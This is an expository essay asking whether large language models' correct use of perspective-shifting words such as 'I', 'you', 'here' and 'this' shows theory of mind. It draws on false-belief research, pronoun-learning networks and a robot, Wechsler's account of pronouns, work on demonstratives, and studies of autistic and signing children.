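# Does correct perspective-shifting language show social understanding in AI systems?

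## Perspective-shifting words, theory of mind and the inference in question

Some words refer to different things depending on who says them. "I" refers to the speaker, "you" to whoever the speaker is addressing, and "here" roughly to the place where the speaker is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly use these words correctly, which could be taken as a sign that they understand other people's points of view. Psychologists call the central part of such understanding theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain what people do. The question is whether using these words correctly shows that a model has theory of mind.

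An invented exchange shows why correct perspective-shifting language can look like social understanding. Mara, who is in Lisbon, tells a model that her brother Tom, who is in Oslo, has just texted her, "I left your keys here." She asks where her keys are. The model answers, "Your keys are in Oslo, so Tom will have to post them to you." Mara writes back, "Then I can't get in here tonight. What would you do?" The model replies, "I would ask a neighbour near you for a spare."

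An adult would follow this exchange easily, even though the referents of the words change several times. In Tom's text, "I" is Tom, "your" means Mara's and "here" is Oslo. In Mara's next message, "I" is Mara, "here" is Lisbon and "you" is the model. In the last reply, "I" is the model and "you" is Mara. A system that gave each word one fixed referent would have made a mistake almost immediately. The model did not, so one might infer from its correct use of perspective-shifting words that it understands perspectives.

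Psychologists have long been drawn to the same inference about children, which Smolík and Chromá, in *About me, you and her*, trace to Jean Piaget's work of 1929. The idea is that when a child starts to use person-referring pronouns correctly, this may indicate growing social understanding, meaning theory of mind together with its use in dealing with others. There is a decent argument for this. If a father tells his daughter "I'll carry you", she can't express the same thing by repeating his words. She has to say "You'll carry me", and to get that right she must have grasped something about who is speaking to whom. Xavier, Villières and colleagues (2025), in *The acquisition of personal pronouns' comprehension and production in French-speaking children*, hold that appropriate reference to people and things requires more than this. The speaker also has to consider the mental states of the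 others in the conversation, including what speaker and listener both take for granted.

### Deictic words and reported speech

Linguists call "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow" deictic words, and philosophers usually call them indexicals. In the stock example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, John and Mary each say "I am hungry". The dictionary meaning is the same both times, but John has said that John is hungry and Mary has said that Mary is. "You" also has a single meaning that can refer to different people on different occasions, whereas an ambiguous word like "bank" has several meanings that a listener has to choose among.

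Pronouns are not always deictic. In "Tom was tired, so he went home", "he" refers back to "Tom", and would do so whoever said the sentence. A test item that uses a pronoun this way measures whether a model can link a pronoun to a name, not whether it keeps track of speakers.

Reported speech makes the tracking harder. Direct speech quotes someone's words, as when Mara writes, "Tom said, 'I left your keys here.'" Indirect speech reports them from the reporter's own position, as in "Tom said that he left my keys there." The meaning is the same, but "I" has become "he", "your" has become "my" and "here" has become "there". A reader of the direct version must interpret "I", "your" and "here" from Tom's position, then return to Mara's for whatever she writes next. The term "perspective-shifting language" covers both the deictic words and constructions like these.

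The model arguably needed no information about Tom's mind to read his text. Schlenker (2010) observes in *Indexicals* that words such as "I" and "here" can be interpreted from the circumstances of the speech act alone: who is talking to whom, where and when. Mara had supplied all of that. Even if Tom is wrong and the keys are really in a coat he left on a train, his "here" still refers to Oslo, because its reference depends on where he is, not on what he believes about the keys.

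The inference uses "perspective" in two senses. In the premise, it means a position in a conversation, fixed by who is speaking, to whom, where and when, while in the conclusion it means a person's view of the world, which may be mistaken. Moving from the first sense to the second requires a further argument, which correct use of "I" and "here" does not provide. There may be such an argument, particularly for words like "this" and "that", because on many accounts what they refer to depends partly on what the speaker intends to single out.

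### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* established the phrase "theory of mind". By their definition, anyone who attributes mental states to himself or to others has a theory of mind. People do this constantly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker sees only the searching, and explains it by inferring that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse.

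Theory of mind has several parts, which children acquire at different ages. In North America and Europe, they typically understand first that people can want different things, then that people can hold different beliefs, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can hold a false belief, and later still that someone can feel one thing and show another. So a child who fails a false-belief test may still understand a fair amount about other minds.

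Even so, psychologists have relied heavily on false belief. Anyone who knows the facts can predict what a person with a true belief will do without thinking about the belief, but the same approach gives the wrong prediction when the belief is false. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, therefore treat success with false beliefs as compelling evidence that a child distinguishes what is in someone's mind from what is in the world.

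The classic false-belief test is a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The correct answer is the cupboard, because that is where Maxi thinks it is.

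Experimenters normally add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, because they cannot learn how a child understands belief if the child has not followed the story. With two possible locations, guessing would be right half the time. Children who fail do considerably worse than that because they name the drawer, where the chocolate actually is, instead of guessing.

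Another precaution is the true-belief control, a matched story in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer is the drawer. Anyone who always names the first hiding place will pass the false-belief story and fail this one.

The experimenter may ask where Maxi will look for the chocolate, where he thinks it is or where he will say it is. All three are belief questions. Even when the question is about where Maxi will look, the child only has to give an answer, and this difference between acting and answering matters a good deal when a language model takes the test.

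A second-order belief is a belief about what another person believes. In *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) test children's reasoning about such beliefs with a longer chocolate story. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. The test question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the correct answer is the drawer, because she does not know that he saw her.

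The flaw in that form of the story is that a child who answers "the toy box" might be reporting either where the chocolate is or where Murat believes it is. Adding one event separates the two: while both children are out, the mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand. Each line of reasoning now leads to a different answer, with the TV stand for the facts, the toy box for Murat's belief, and the drawer for Ayla's belief about Murat's belief. A test designer can use the same device to learn from a wrong answer how it was reached.

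### The usual ages

Children typically begin to use "I", "me" and "you" at around eighteen months, according to *Are palm reversals the pronoun reversals of sign language?*, although Smolík and Chromá cite observations that put "I" at about 25 months and "you" at about 28. Some children go through a period of pronoun reversal, using or understanding "you" as "I" and "I" as "you". In typical development this is generally over by two and a half. Most English-speaking children have mastered both words by the age of three, according to *The learning of first and second pronouns in English* (Oshima-Takane, Takane and Shultz, 1999). Mastery here means using and understanding the words in ordinary conversation, and Xavier and colleagues cite work in which children still interpret some pronouns poorly at six and a half.

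Children pass the false-belief test later. Wellman and colleagues pooled the published experiments and found that children answer half the questions correctly at about 44 months. Up to about 41 months they are reliably wrong, and from about 48 months they are right more often than chance. Some researchers argue, based on tests that require no spoken answer, that infants already understand false belief, but that claim is contentious, and most of the field still thinks this understanding develops in the preschool years.

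Arslan and colleagues report that children take a further one to three years to pass second-order tests. *Desires and beliefs* (Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which the ability begins to emerge at five or six, children give about 65 per cent correct answers at seven, and typically developing children make no errors by eleven.

A typical child therefore handles "I" and "you" for about a year before passing the classic test. This seems to count against the inference, but the averages alone are not conclusive, because they come from different children in different studies. Also, a three-year-old who fails the Maxi task may still understand desires and ignorance, which could be all the theory of mind that pronouns require.

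### What a dissociation would show

A dissociation would settle the question, or come closer to settling it. In a dissociation, one ability is present and another is absent, which shows that the first does not require the second. The inference from perspective-shifting language to social understanding assumes that anyone who can shift perspective in language can also attribute mental states. One well-documented person who uses perspective-shifting words correctly but cannot attribute beliefs is enough to refute that assumption.

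The inference holds only if correct use of perspective-shifting words guarantees theory of mind. A child who passes false-belief tests but muddles "I" and "you" does not count against the inference, because this dissociation shows only that someone can have theory of mind without using the words correctly.

A claim that an ability is absent also needs evidence. A child may fail a false-belief test because the story was too long or the question was confusing, and such a failure is not evidence that the ability is missing. Good evidence of a dissociation includes control questions that the child answers correctly, and preferably more than one kind of belief test.

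If the two abilities rise and fall together across children, that supports the inference, but less than one might hope, because children with strong general language tend to do well on both pronouns and talk about the mind. Smolík and Chromá raise this problem about earlier studies in which researchers did not separate general language from the other abilities.

Evidence from children can weaken the inference from correct usage to social understanding in language models more than it can support it. If some people use perspective-shifting words without understanding beliefs, then the words do not require that understanding, and there is little reason to assume a model has it. But even if every child who masters the words understands beliefs, this may only reflect how children learn. They pick up pronouns from people they are looking at, playing with and wanting things from, whereas a model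 learns them from an enormous quantity of text and might arrive at the same usage by another route.

If a speaker can use pronouns correctly without theory of mind, then correct use doesn't prove that a model has it. Correct pronouns might still make theory of mind somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on how easily a model without theory of mind could produce the same sentences.

### Three things an evaluator might mean

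"The model understands perspectives" is too vague to test. It could be a claim about the words the model uses, what it can report about other people's beliefs, or what it does with those beliefs. The example of Mara's keys will separate these three claims.

The most modest claim is that the model follows the rules for using perspective-shifting words. The evidence for this is linguistic. An evaluator needs sets of items in which only the speaker, the listener or the place changes, and the right answer changes with it. The names and places should be new so that the model cannot rely on sentences from its training data. The items should include direct and indirect versions of the same report, and should test whether the model both produces and interprets the words correctly. They don't need to involve false beliefs. For some purposes, such as translating a conversation or writing up a meeting,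 following these rules may be all that matters.

A stronger claim is that the model can say what others believe. Suppose Tom left the keys on the hall table and went to work, and his flatmate then put them in a drawer. Where will Tom look for them when he gets home? The question contains no deictic words, so even perfect command of "I" and "here" does not help the model answer it. Testing the claim requires belief questions, along with control questions about the facts and a true-belief control in which Tom watches the keys go into the drawer. A test of second-order belief should use a story in which each level of reasoning leads to a different answer, as in the story with the TV stand.

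For a model working as an assistant, the most important claim is that it uses what others believe when it acts. Suppose the model handles Mara's messages, has heard from the flatmate that the keys are in the drawer, and must get Tom to post them during a short stop at home. "Please post Mara's keys" will send him to an empty table, but a message that mentions the drawer will work. No one has asked the model what Tom believes, and a model could answer that question correctly and still send the useless message.

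The evidence for this claim is an action test, a task in which success depends on what another agent knows or believes. The test needs its own control, because a model that mentions the drawer may be passing on everything it has heard. In the control, Tom should already know about the drawer, and the model should have a reason not to tell him again, such as a tight limit on message length. The result supports the claim only if the model's behaviour changes when only Tom's knowledge is changed.

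In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the disagreement about whether models have theory of mind to two readings of the word "have", and each of these claims can be read either way. One researcher may mean that a model given an action infers the same mental state from it as people do. Another may mean that the model uses the same computation as people to get from the action to the mental state. A stricter researcher may also require that this shared computation be a working theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, which the model runs backwards from the action to its causes.

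Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test. An animal or child that sees a red dot on its forehead in a mirror and reaches for its own forehead is credited with recognising itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass the test, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or children.

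They would like to see more work on the computations. That is probably more than someone needs when deciding whether to use a model in one well-defined job, where matching answers over a wide and varied set of cases may be enough. But if the model will be used in situations that nobody thought to test, it matters in practice whether it predicted that Tom would go to the hall table because it kept track of what he had seen, or because people in stories usually look where they last put things.

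## What a speaker must know to use "I", "you", "here" and "this" correctly

To use "I" correctly, a speaker must know both the word's general meaning and who is speaking. Kaplan (1977) distinguishes the two in *Demonstratives*. In his account, each deictic word has a fixed meaning, called its character, which is a rule that determines its referent from facts about the situation of speech.

We can describe a speech situation by its speaker *s*, addressee *a*, place *p* and day *d*. The rules for some of the most common words are then very short.

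- "I" refers to *s*, whoever is speaking.
- "You" refers to *a*, whoever the speaker is addressing.
- "Here" refers to *p*, the place where the speaker is.
- "Tomorrow" refers to *d* + 1, the day after the day of speaking.

None of the four items is a belief. Kaplan calls words like "I" and "tomorrow" pure indexicals and holds that their rules determine what they refer to, whatever the speaker thinks or intends. If a man who believes he is Napoleon points at his doctor and says "I am hungry", he has said that he himself is hungry.

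When someone in a crowded room says "That is mine", the four items do not determine what "that" refers to. Kaplan classes "that" as a true demonstrative, a word that needs an accompanying demonstration, typically pointing at something in view.

The rules for "here" and "you" are more complicated than the list suggests. Someone can point to a place on a map and say "In two weeks I will be here", and then "here" works like "that". The rule for "here" also doesn't specify how large the place is. When Mara writes that she can't get in here tonight, she means her home, not the whole of Lisbon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the speaker's intention to address someone plausibly helps to determine who "you" refers to. This intention can matter at a dinner table for eight, though it hardly matters when only two people are talking.

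### Small networks that learned "me" and "you"

Two studies bear on whether something could learn these rules without any grasp of minds. *A connectionist model of the learning of personal pronouns in English* (Shultz, Buckingham and Oshima-Takane, 1994) showed that a small neural network could learn "me" and "you". *Learning of First, Second, and Third Person Pronouns* (Oshima-Takane, Takane and Takane, 1998) added "he" and "she" and looked closely at what the networks had learned.

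The networks had three inputs: the speaker, the addressee and the referent (the person the speaker was talking about). Each input was a number that stood for a person. The child was 0, the mother +2, the father −2, and another woman and man were +1 and −1. The output was one of four pronouns. Each network began with no internal units between input and output, and the learning procedure added them one at a time whenever progress stalled.

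The target function, which defines correct use, compares these numbers. Call them S, A and R. The right pronoun is "me" if S equals R and "you" if A equals R. Otherwise it is "he" if R is negative and "she" if it is not (the researchers treated the child as a girl). They wrote the test for "me" as

y₁ = sigmoid(−c[(S − R)² − 0.125])

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c is a large number such as 5,000. If speaker and referent are the same person, the square bracket equals −0.125 and y₁ is practically 1. Any two different people are at least 1 apart, so for them the bracket is at least 0.875 and y₁ is practically 0. The test for "you" is the same with A in place of S.

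Training had three phases. In the first, the four other people spoke, using only "me" and "you". The second phase added "he" and "she", and the third added examples in which the child spoke. The researchers trained 20 networks in each of three conditions. During the first two phases, one group received only speech addressed to the child, another received only speech the child overheard, and the third received equal amounts of both. The table gives the average number of epochs, or passes through the training examples, that the networks needed.

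| Speech in the first two phases | "Me" and "you" | "He" and "she" added | Child's own speech added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to the child | 96.8 | 281.2 | 458.2 |
| Overheard | 266.8 | 742.8 | 31.2 |
| Both | 243.9 | 771.2 | 10.8 |

The networks that received only speech addressed to the child were quickest at first because they had learned an easier but incorrect rule. In such speech, "you" always means the child and "me" always means someone else, such as the mother. A network can therefore treat "you" as the child's name and "me" as a word for anyone else, and be right every time without tracking who is speaking. If it then has to speak as the child, it will call the child "you" and the mother "me". Some children also make this error, which is called pronoun reversal.

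Adding "he" and "she" only partly fixed this. The networks learned to use "me" only for the speaker, but they still called the child "you" almost regardless of whom the speaker was addressing, and they called every other addressee "he" or "she". They corrected these errors only when they received the child's own speech, which is why the last phase took so long.

The easy rule fails in overheard speech because "you" refers to one person now and another a moment later, and the same person is "me", "you" and "she" in turn. Only a rule based on who is speaking and who is being spoken to fits all the examples. Networks took longer to learn this rule. At first they made a different mistake, such as using "you" for anyone who was not speaking, until examples with "he" and "she" corrected it. Once learned, though, the rule carried over to the child's own speech with little further training. One network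 in the overheard condition and four in the mixed condition needed no further training.

The 1999 study by Oshima-Takane and colleagues also linked error-free learning to having more speakers and to already knowing that they all belong to one kind, person. The researchers built that knowledge into the 1998 networks by placing everyone on a single numerical scale.

These networks learned when to produce each pronoun even though they had no means of representing a belief or a desire. However, the researchers told them who was speaking, to whom and about whom, which a child has to work out. The networks also never had to interpret a pronoun, although "me" and "you" are easy to interpret once the speaker and addressee are known, because each word then has only one possible referent.

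Nearly all the text in a language model's initial training is overheard speech in this sense. In novels, interviews and forum threads, people address each other or a general reader, much as in the condition where the networks did well. The comparison is loose because a language model does not receive the speaker and the addressee as numbers. But text often identifies them with words such as "said Tom", and in a chat special markers separate the user's turns from the model's.

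### A robot that learned "I" and "you" from a ball game

In *A Robot That Uses Existing Vocabulary to Infer Non-Visual Word Meanings*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) had a robot, Nico, learn from a camera and two microphones. Nico watched two people pass a ball back and forth while saying "I got the ball", "You got the ball", or the same sentence with the other person's name.

The robot learned in two steps. It already had meanings for "got" and "ball", so when someone said "I got the ball", it found the person with the ball and took "I" to refer to that person on that occasion. Then it listed what was true of the person at that moment, such as being on the left, having the ball and speaking. Over many utterances, it used chi-square tests, which check whether two things occur together more often than chance predicts, to find which of these properties best matched each word.

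For example, suppose that 12 of 40 utterances contain "I", and that in 14 of the 40 the person with the ball is also the speaker. If "I" had nothing to do with speaking, about 12 × 14 ÷ 40 = 4.2 utterances would meet both conditions by chance. If 11 do, speaking is a strong candidate for the meaning of "I". The robot chose the candidate with the highest chi-square value, and could use it to interpret new sentences once the value passed 3.84, the conventional 5 per cent threshold.

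Gold and Scassellati ran the experiment with three pairs of people and stopped each run after the robot had recognised 40 utterances. By then, the robot had the right definitions of both words in every run. The table shows the utterance from which each definition stayed correct.

| Pair | "I" | "You" | Errors about which way a person was facing |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. K. | 2 | 30 | 22.5% |
| J. H. | 17 | 36 | 22.5% |
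| M. D. | 4 | 7 | 30% |

The robot took longer to learn "you" than "I" in every run. Gold and Scassellati explain that it needed to know which way the speaker was facing to learn "you", but not to learn "I". But the robot learned "you" fastest with the pair that had the most facing errors, so the individual figures from only three runs don't mean much.

The designers had supplied the roles of speaker and addressee in advance, and the robot learned only which word went with which role. Before learning began, its software already contained a relation for telling, with one slot for the person speaking and another for the person spoken to, and either slot could be a word's meaning. The robot identified the speaker by comparing the volume at its two microphones. If the speaker's face was in profile, it took the other person to be the addressee, and if the speaker faced the camera, it took itself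 to be. To fit this scheme, participants were instructed to look at each other when they said "you" and at the robot when they used a name.

This limits what the experiment shows about children. A child must first notice that someone is addressing someone, which may take some sense of what people are trying to do. The limitation matters less for language models, since a transcript or chat usually labels the roles.

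### Wechsler's argument that "I" and "you" need theory of mind

Wechsler (2010), in *What 'you' and 'I' mean to each other*, argues that the simple rules misdescribe these pronouns. He begins with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Perry had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Only the thought "I am making a mess" explains why he stopped and fixed the sack. Wechsler calls this way of thinking about oneself "self-ascription". To be sure Perry understood, another shopper would have had to say "You are making a mess", because Perry might not have realised that any other description referred to him.

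On Wechsler's account, only the speaker can interpret "I" from grammar alone, and only the addressee can interpret "you" that way. Everyone else has to infer the referent. Suppose Mary says to Paula, "I like Austin". Paula can't get the referent of "I" from grammar, so she uses theory of mind to model what Mary believes. Mary's belief involves her self-notion, Wechsler's term for the notion through which she thinks of herself. Since this is necessarily a notion of Mary, Paula concludes that Mary likes Austin. People therefore need theory of mind to understand someone else's "I" and to say "you", but not to say "I" or to understand "you" when someone addresses them.

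Children tend to say "I" and understand "you" before they can say "you" and understand "I", as his account predicts. He argues that if children simply learned that "I" refers to the speaker, they should manage the word equally well in speaking and in listening. He also cites the trouble that autistic children have with these pronouns. Surveys of up to about 500 languages have found no simple plural "you" that can refer only to the people addressed and never include their absent friends or relatives. On his account such a word is impossible, because grammar specifies who self-ascribes, not whom the pronoun refers to.

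In another argument, a teacher tells a class, "Write your name at the top of the page." Each child understands that they must write their own name. If "you" just meant someone being addressed, a child could comply by writing a classmate's name.

The robot Nico is a counterexample to the claim that correct interpretation requires theory of mind. When the two people spoke to each other, Nico was a bystander. On Wechsler's account, a bystander must infer the referents of both "I" and "you" from what goes on in other people's minds. Nico could not represent other minds, but it still found the right meanings. Many of the networks also learned to produce "you" for the addressee without any model of what that person believed.

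Paula's inference shows why they could do this. Mary's self-notion is always a notion of Mary, so reasoning about her mind to interpret "I" always leads to the person who is speaking. "I" refers to Mary even if she is wrong about Austin or her own name. In the story of Maxi's chocolate, by contrast, taking account of what Maxi believes changes the answer. We therefore can't tell from a correct interpretation of "I" whether someone modelled the speaker's mind or just checked who was speaking. Wechsler may be right about how people interpret "I", but a machine could still interpret it correctly by checking who is speaking.

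The standard theory can handle the classroom case with a small addition, applying the rule for "you" separately to each addressee. Wechsler accepts that such a repair would partly reproduce his results, but objects that nothing in the standard theory requires it, while his own theory gives the right interpretation automatically. This favours his theory as an explanation of English, but a learner with the repaired rule would still write the right name.

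The order in which children acquire the four uses is harder to dismiss, and the network results can't explain it because the networks only produced pronouns. But children typically master "I" and "you" about a year before they pass a false-belief test. So if Wechsler is right that pronouns require a theory of mind, that theory of mind must be something less than an understanding of false belief.

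Perry's story illustrates something the simple learners lack. A system can work out that "you" refers to a certain machine without acting on it, just as Perry knew that a shopper had a torn sack before he realized the sack was his. If a user tells an assistant "You have left the file open" and it closes the file, it has connected the word to its own actions, which is more than finding a referent. By Wechsler's account, however, making that connection does not require theory of mind.

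### Whether "this" and "that" encode the listener's attention

Demonstratives give stronger evidence for a built-in social element. English speakers usually explain "this" as near and "that" as far. Woensdregt, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2022), in *Language universals rely on social cognition*, formalize this using the positions of the object (r) and the speaker (S). The strength of "this" for an object is −|r − S|, which falls with distance from the speaker, and the strength of "that" is |r − S|. Spanish has three words, and two of them also depend on the listener's position (L). The strength of *ese*, for objects far from the speaker but near the listener, is |r − S| − |r − L|. The strength of *aquel*, for objects far from both, is |r − S| + |r − L|.

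Fifty native speakers each of English, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish saw pictures of two people at a table with four objects. They took the part of the speaker and chose a demonstrative to complete a request that began "Now I need". The listener's position affected the Portuguese and Spanish speakers' choices. Formulas that use only the speaker's position fitted the English and Italian choices better.

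A second experiment, also with 50 people per language, varied where the listener was looking. A speaker may say "this" to draw the listener's eyes closer and "that" to send them further away, even when the object is at a middling distance. To model this, the researchers added 1 to the strength of "this" for any object nearer the speaker than the one the listener was looking at, and 1 to the strength of "that" for any object further away. They compared the models with and without the addition across a grid of parameter settings. For Portuguese, the model with the addition fit better in 999 settings and worse in 65. For Spanish, it fit better in 982 and worse in 83. There was no clear result for English (489 better, 583 worse) or Italian (532 better, 545 worse).

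In *Demonstratives as attention tools*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2024) extended the work to ten languages and drew a bolder conclusion, that representations of the listener's attention are part of what demonstratives mean rather than something speakers add by general reasoning about the conversation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Words like ‘this’ and ‘that’ act as attention tools across languages* (2024), "this one" sometimes meant the one close to me, the one we are both looking at, or the one over here, where you should look. The speakers were largely unaware of this and reported mainly marking distance.

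Diessel and Coventry (2020), in *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*, give the listener a smaller role. They agree that demonstratives serve to establish joint attention, but think that the speaker's body normally provides the frame of reference. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) describes the debate between speaker-centred and socially centred accounts as central to the field.

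Even if the listener's attention is part of the meaning, a simple learner might still learn it. A network could take as inputs the positions of the speaker, the listener, the object and whatever the listener is looking at. To capture the effect that Woensdregt and colleagues modelled, it would then make one more comparison of numbers, much like checking whether speaker and referent are the same. Gold and Scassellati report that a later version of their system did learn the near and far senses of "this" and "that". Also learning the effect of attention would seem to require another input, not a different kind of learner.

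One objection to this is that attention is a mental state, so anyone who tracks it is already attributing something to a mind. *Meaning as mentalization* makes a similar point about accounts of word learning that replace mind-reading with attention tracking. But in the pictures the listener always attended to the object she was looking at, so the choices cannot show whether participants responded to her attention or to the direction of her gaze. A test that separates the two would need a listener who stares at a cup while thinking about something else. Attending to a cup is also different from having a belief about it, so someone who tracks attention may still be unable to track a false belief. Even on the strong interpretation, then, demonstratives require only part of social understanding.

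Interpreting "that" can be more demanding than choosing it, because the listener has to find the object. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Kaplan later changed his mind about pointing and came to think that the speaker's intention determines what "that" refers to, while the gesture expresses that intention. If a speaker waves vaguely towards a dozen objects, the listener has to work out which one the speaker has in mind. Conventionalists, including Una Stojnić, reply that the listener need only work out the structure of the discourse, which they think includes pointing. In "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him", "him" refers to Stanley if Liz is joining in and to Phil if she is punishing Phil. Critics answer that a listener may have to consider the speaker's state of mind to decide which structure is right.

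If distance, a clear gesture or an earlier mention leaves only one candidate, the listener can find the referent without considering anyone's mind. Mind-reading could matter when several candidates remain. Ronderos, Zhang and Rubio-Fernandez report that children learn demonstratives early but still do not use them like adults at ten or eleven. The difficulty of cases with several candidates may be part of the reason.

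### The least information each expression needs

Possessives and direct speech need only small extensions of the same rules. To use "mine" correctly, one must know who is speaking and who owns what. In direct speech, the rules apply to the quoted speaker's situation, so a reader of "Pig said, 'You win'" has to know whom Pig was talking to.

"This" and "that" also differ in how precisely they locate an object. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), English speakers' ratings of "this" depended sharply on how close the object was, while their ratings of "that" were similar for medium and long distances. A test item with an object halfway down the table may therefore have no single right answer.

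The middle column of the table lists the minimum a speaker or listener needs to know in a simple case. The last column lists complications that require more information, which may include what someone intends or is attending to.

| Expression | Least information needed | Cases that need more |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "you" | Who is speaking and to whom | Several people could be the addressee |
| "Mine", "yours" | Who is speaking and to whom, and what belongs to each | Loose possession, as in "my bus" |
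| "This", "that" | How far the object is from the speaker, and a gesture or earlier mention that singles it out | The gesture covers several objects, or the listener is looking elsewhere |
| "Here" | Where the speaker is | The size of the place is unclear, or the speaker is pointing at a map |
| "Tomorrow" | The day of speaking | The recipient opens the message on a later day |
| Pronouns in direct speech | Who spoke the quoted words, and to whom | One quotation contains another |

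## Children in whom pronoun use and theory of mind come apart

If using "I" and "you" correctly requires only knowing who is speaking to whom, then some children should use both words correctly and still fail false-belief tests. Typical three-year-olds seem to do this. Autistic children are also relevant because autism often brings difficulty with theory of mind, and descriptions of autism have mentioned pronoun reversal since Kanner's first report in 1943.

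### Typical three-year-olds

Girouard and colleagues followed French-speaking children as they learned pronouns, in a 1997 study that Xavier and colleagues summarise. The children understood first-, second- and third-person pronouns at 21 to 22 months. They began to say "I" at about 26 months and "you" at about 29. The average child gets only half of false-belief questions right at 44 months, more than a year later.

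These ages come from different children, but some three-year-olds must both use "I" and "you" correctly and fail a false-belief test. Suppose that 90 per cent use the pronouns correctly and 70 per cent fail the test (both figures are invented). Even if the 10 per cent who get the pronouns wrong all fail the test, another 60 per cent fail it while using the pronouns correctly. There must be some overlap if most three-year-olds use the pronouns correctly and most fail the test, and the evidence supports both.

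Children who use pronouns correctly in ordinary conversation do less well in a stricter test. In *Personal Pronoun Comprehension in Addressed and Non-Addressed Situations* (Artis, Luyster and colleagues, 2025), two experimenters hid stickers and gave clues such as "It's in your box" while looking at the person they were addressing. The 22 non-autistic children were 44 months old on average, and the 22 autistic children, who had similar vocabularies, were 62 months old. Both groups understood "my" and "your" more often than chance, though the non-autistic children did better with "your".

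Both groups also did better when "your" referred to the child than when it referred to an experimenter. Their mistakes more often came from a bias towards themselves than from swapping the two pronouns. A child with this bias will interpret "your" correctly whenever it refers to her, so a test that only uses "your" in this way will overestimate what she understands.

### Autistic children who rarely reverse pronouns

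Barokova and Tager-Flusberg (2020), in *Person-reference in autism spectrum disorder*, recorded 38 autistic children talking with a parent at ages two, three and four. As the children grew older, they used more pronouns for themselves and the parent. Only one of the 38 made a pronoun error. If the social difficulties that come with autism were enough to cause pronoun reversal, many more of the children should have made such errors.

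This is weaker evidence of a dissociation than it looks. The study's standardised tests measured language, so they don't show which children understood belief. Most of the children probably didn't at two or three, but the same is true of typical children.

A child who is unsure of a pronoun can also avoid it. Shield, Meier and Tager-Flusberg (2015), in *The Use of Sign Language Pronouns by Native-Signing Children with Autism*, describe two earlier studies in which experimenters showed children photographs and asked who was in them. In one, 8 of 11 autistic children gave their own name instead of saying "me", compared with 4 of 22 other children at the same language level. In the other, 10 of 12 autistic participants used their own name, compared with 4 of 12 in the comparison group. Yet autistic children of this age understand "you" and "me" almost perfectly when tested. They seem to know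 the words but prefer the names, so a child who rarely reverses pronouns in free conversation may still avoid using them where they are called for.

Other researchers have found more reversals. In *"You're telling me!" The prevalence and predictors of pronoun reversals*, Naigles, Cheng and colleagues (2016) visited 15 autistic and 18 typical children six times, four months apart, and recorded each child playing with their mother for half an hour. The autistic children were about a year older so that the two groups would have similar language skills. The table gives the average percentage of pronouns the children reversed.

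| Visits | Typical children | Autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 1.67% | 6.42% |
| Last three | 0.68% | 4.15% |

Autistic children reversed more pronouns than typical children but still got the great majority right. Rates in other studies vary more widely. According to *Are palm reversals the pronoun reversals of sign language?*, Kanner saw reversal or confusion in 7 of 11 children, and a 1994 study found that six autistic children aged three to nine reversed about 13 per cent of their pronouns.

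### Signing children

In American Sign Language, a signer expresses "me" by pointing at herself and "you" by pointing at the person she is addressing. If the only reason autistic children struggle with spoken pronouns were that the sound of a word like "you" doesn't show whom it refers to, they should have no trouble with pronouns in sign.

Shield, Meier and Tager-Flusberg tested this with 15 autistic children who had grown up with the language and 18 typical deaf children. Both groups averaged about nine years old. The experimenter showed each child a picture of that child, then one of the experimenter, and asked each time who it was. One autistic child did not respond.

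| Sign produced | Typical children | Autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| "Me" | 15 of 18 | 5 of 14 |
| "You" | 18 of 18 | 7 of 14 |

No child in either group reversed a pronoun. Most of the children who didn't use a pronoun gave a name, which is a good answer to "Who is this?" Three typical children also gave their own names. In the autistic children's spontaneous signing, the researchers found only two possible reversals, both from a boy who was echoing the examiner. In UT Austin's *A New Look at Language Delay in Children With Autism* (2015), Shield concludes that the opacity of spoken pronouns is not the root of the problem.

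Much of the gap may come from general language ability. Across both groups, children who understood sign language better also produced more pronouns (a correlation of 0.67). The researchers then compared the six autistic children with the best language and the six typical children with the weakest. Four of the six in each group signed "me". All six typical children and four of the autistic children signed "you", a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

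The later paper on palm reversals includes false-belief scores for an overlapping sample of 17 autistic and 24 typical signers. Four times, the children saw picture cards telling a story much like the one about Maxi's chocolate and chose between two endings. The typical children chose correctly 82 per cent of the time and the autistic children 58 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The autistic group was not much better than chance at false belief, though the earlier study had found hardly any reversals among many of the same children.

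This is suggestive, but the belief scores are group averages, so the autistic children who produced pronouns may be the same ones who passed the belief test. To find a dissociation, we would need to compare each child's pronoun use with that child's belief score.

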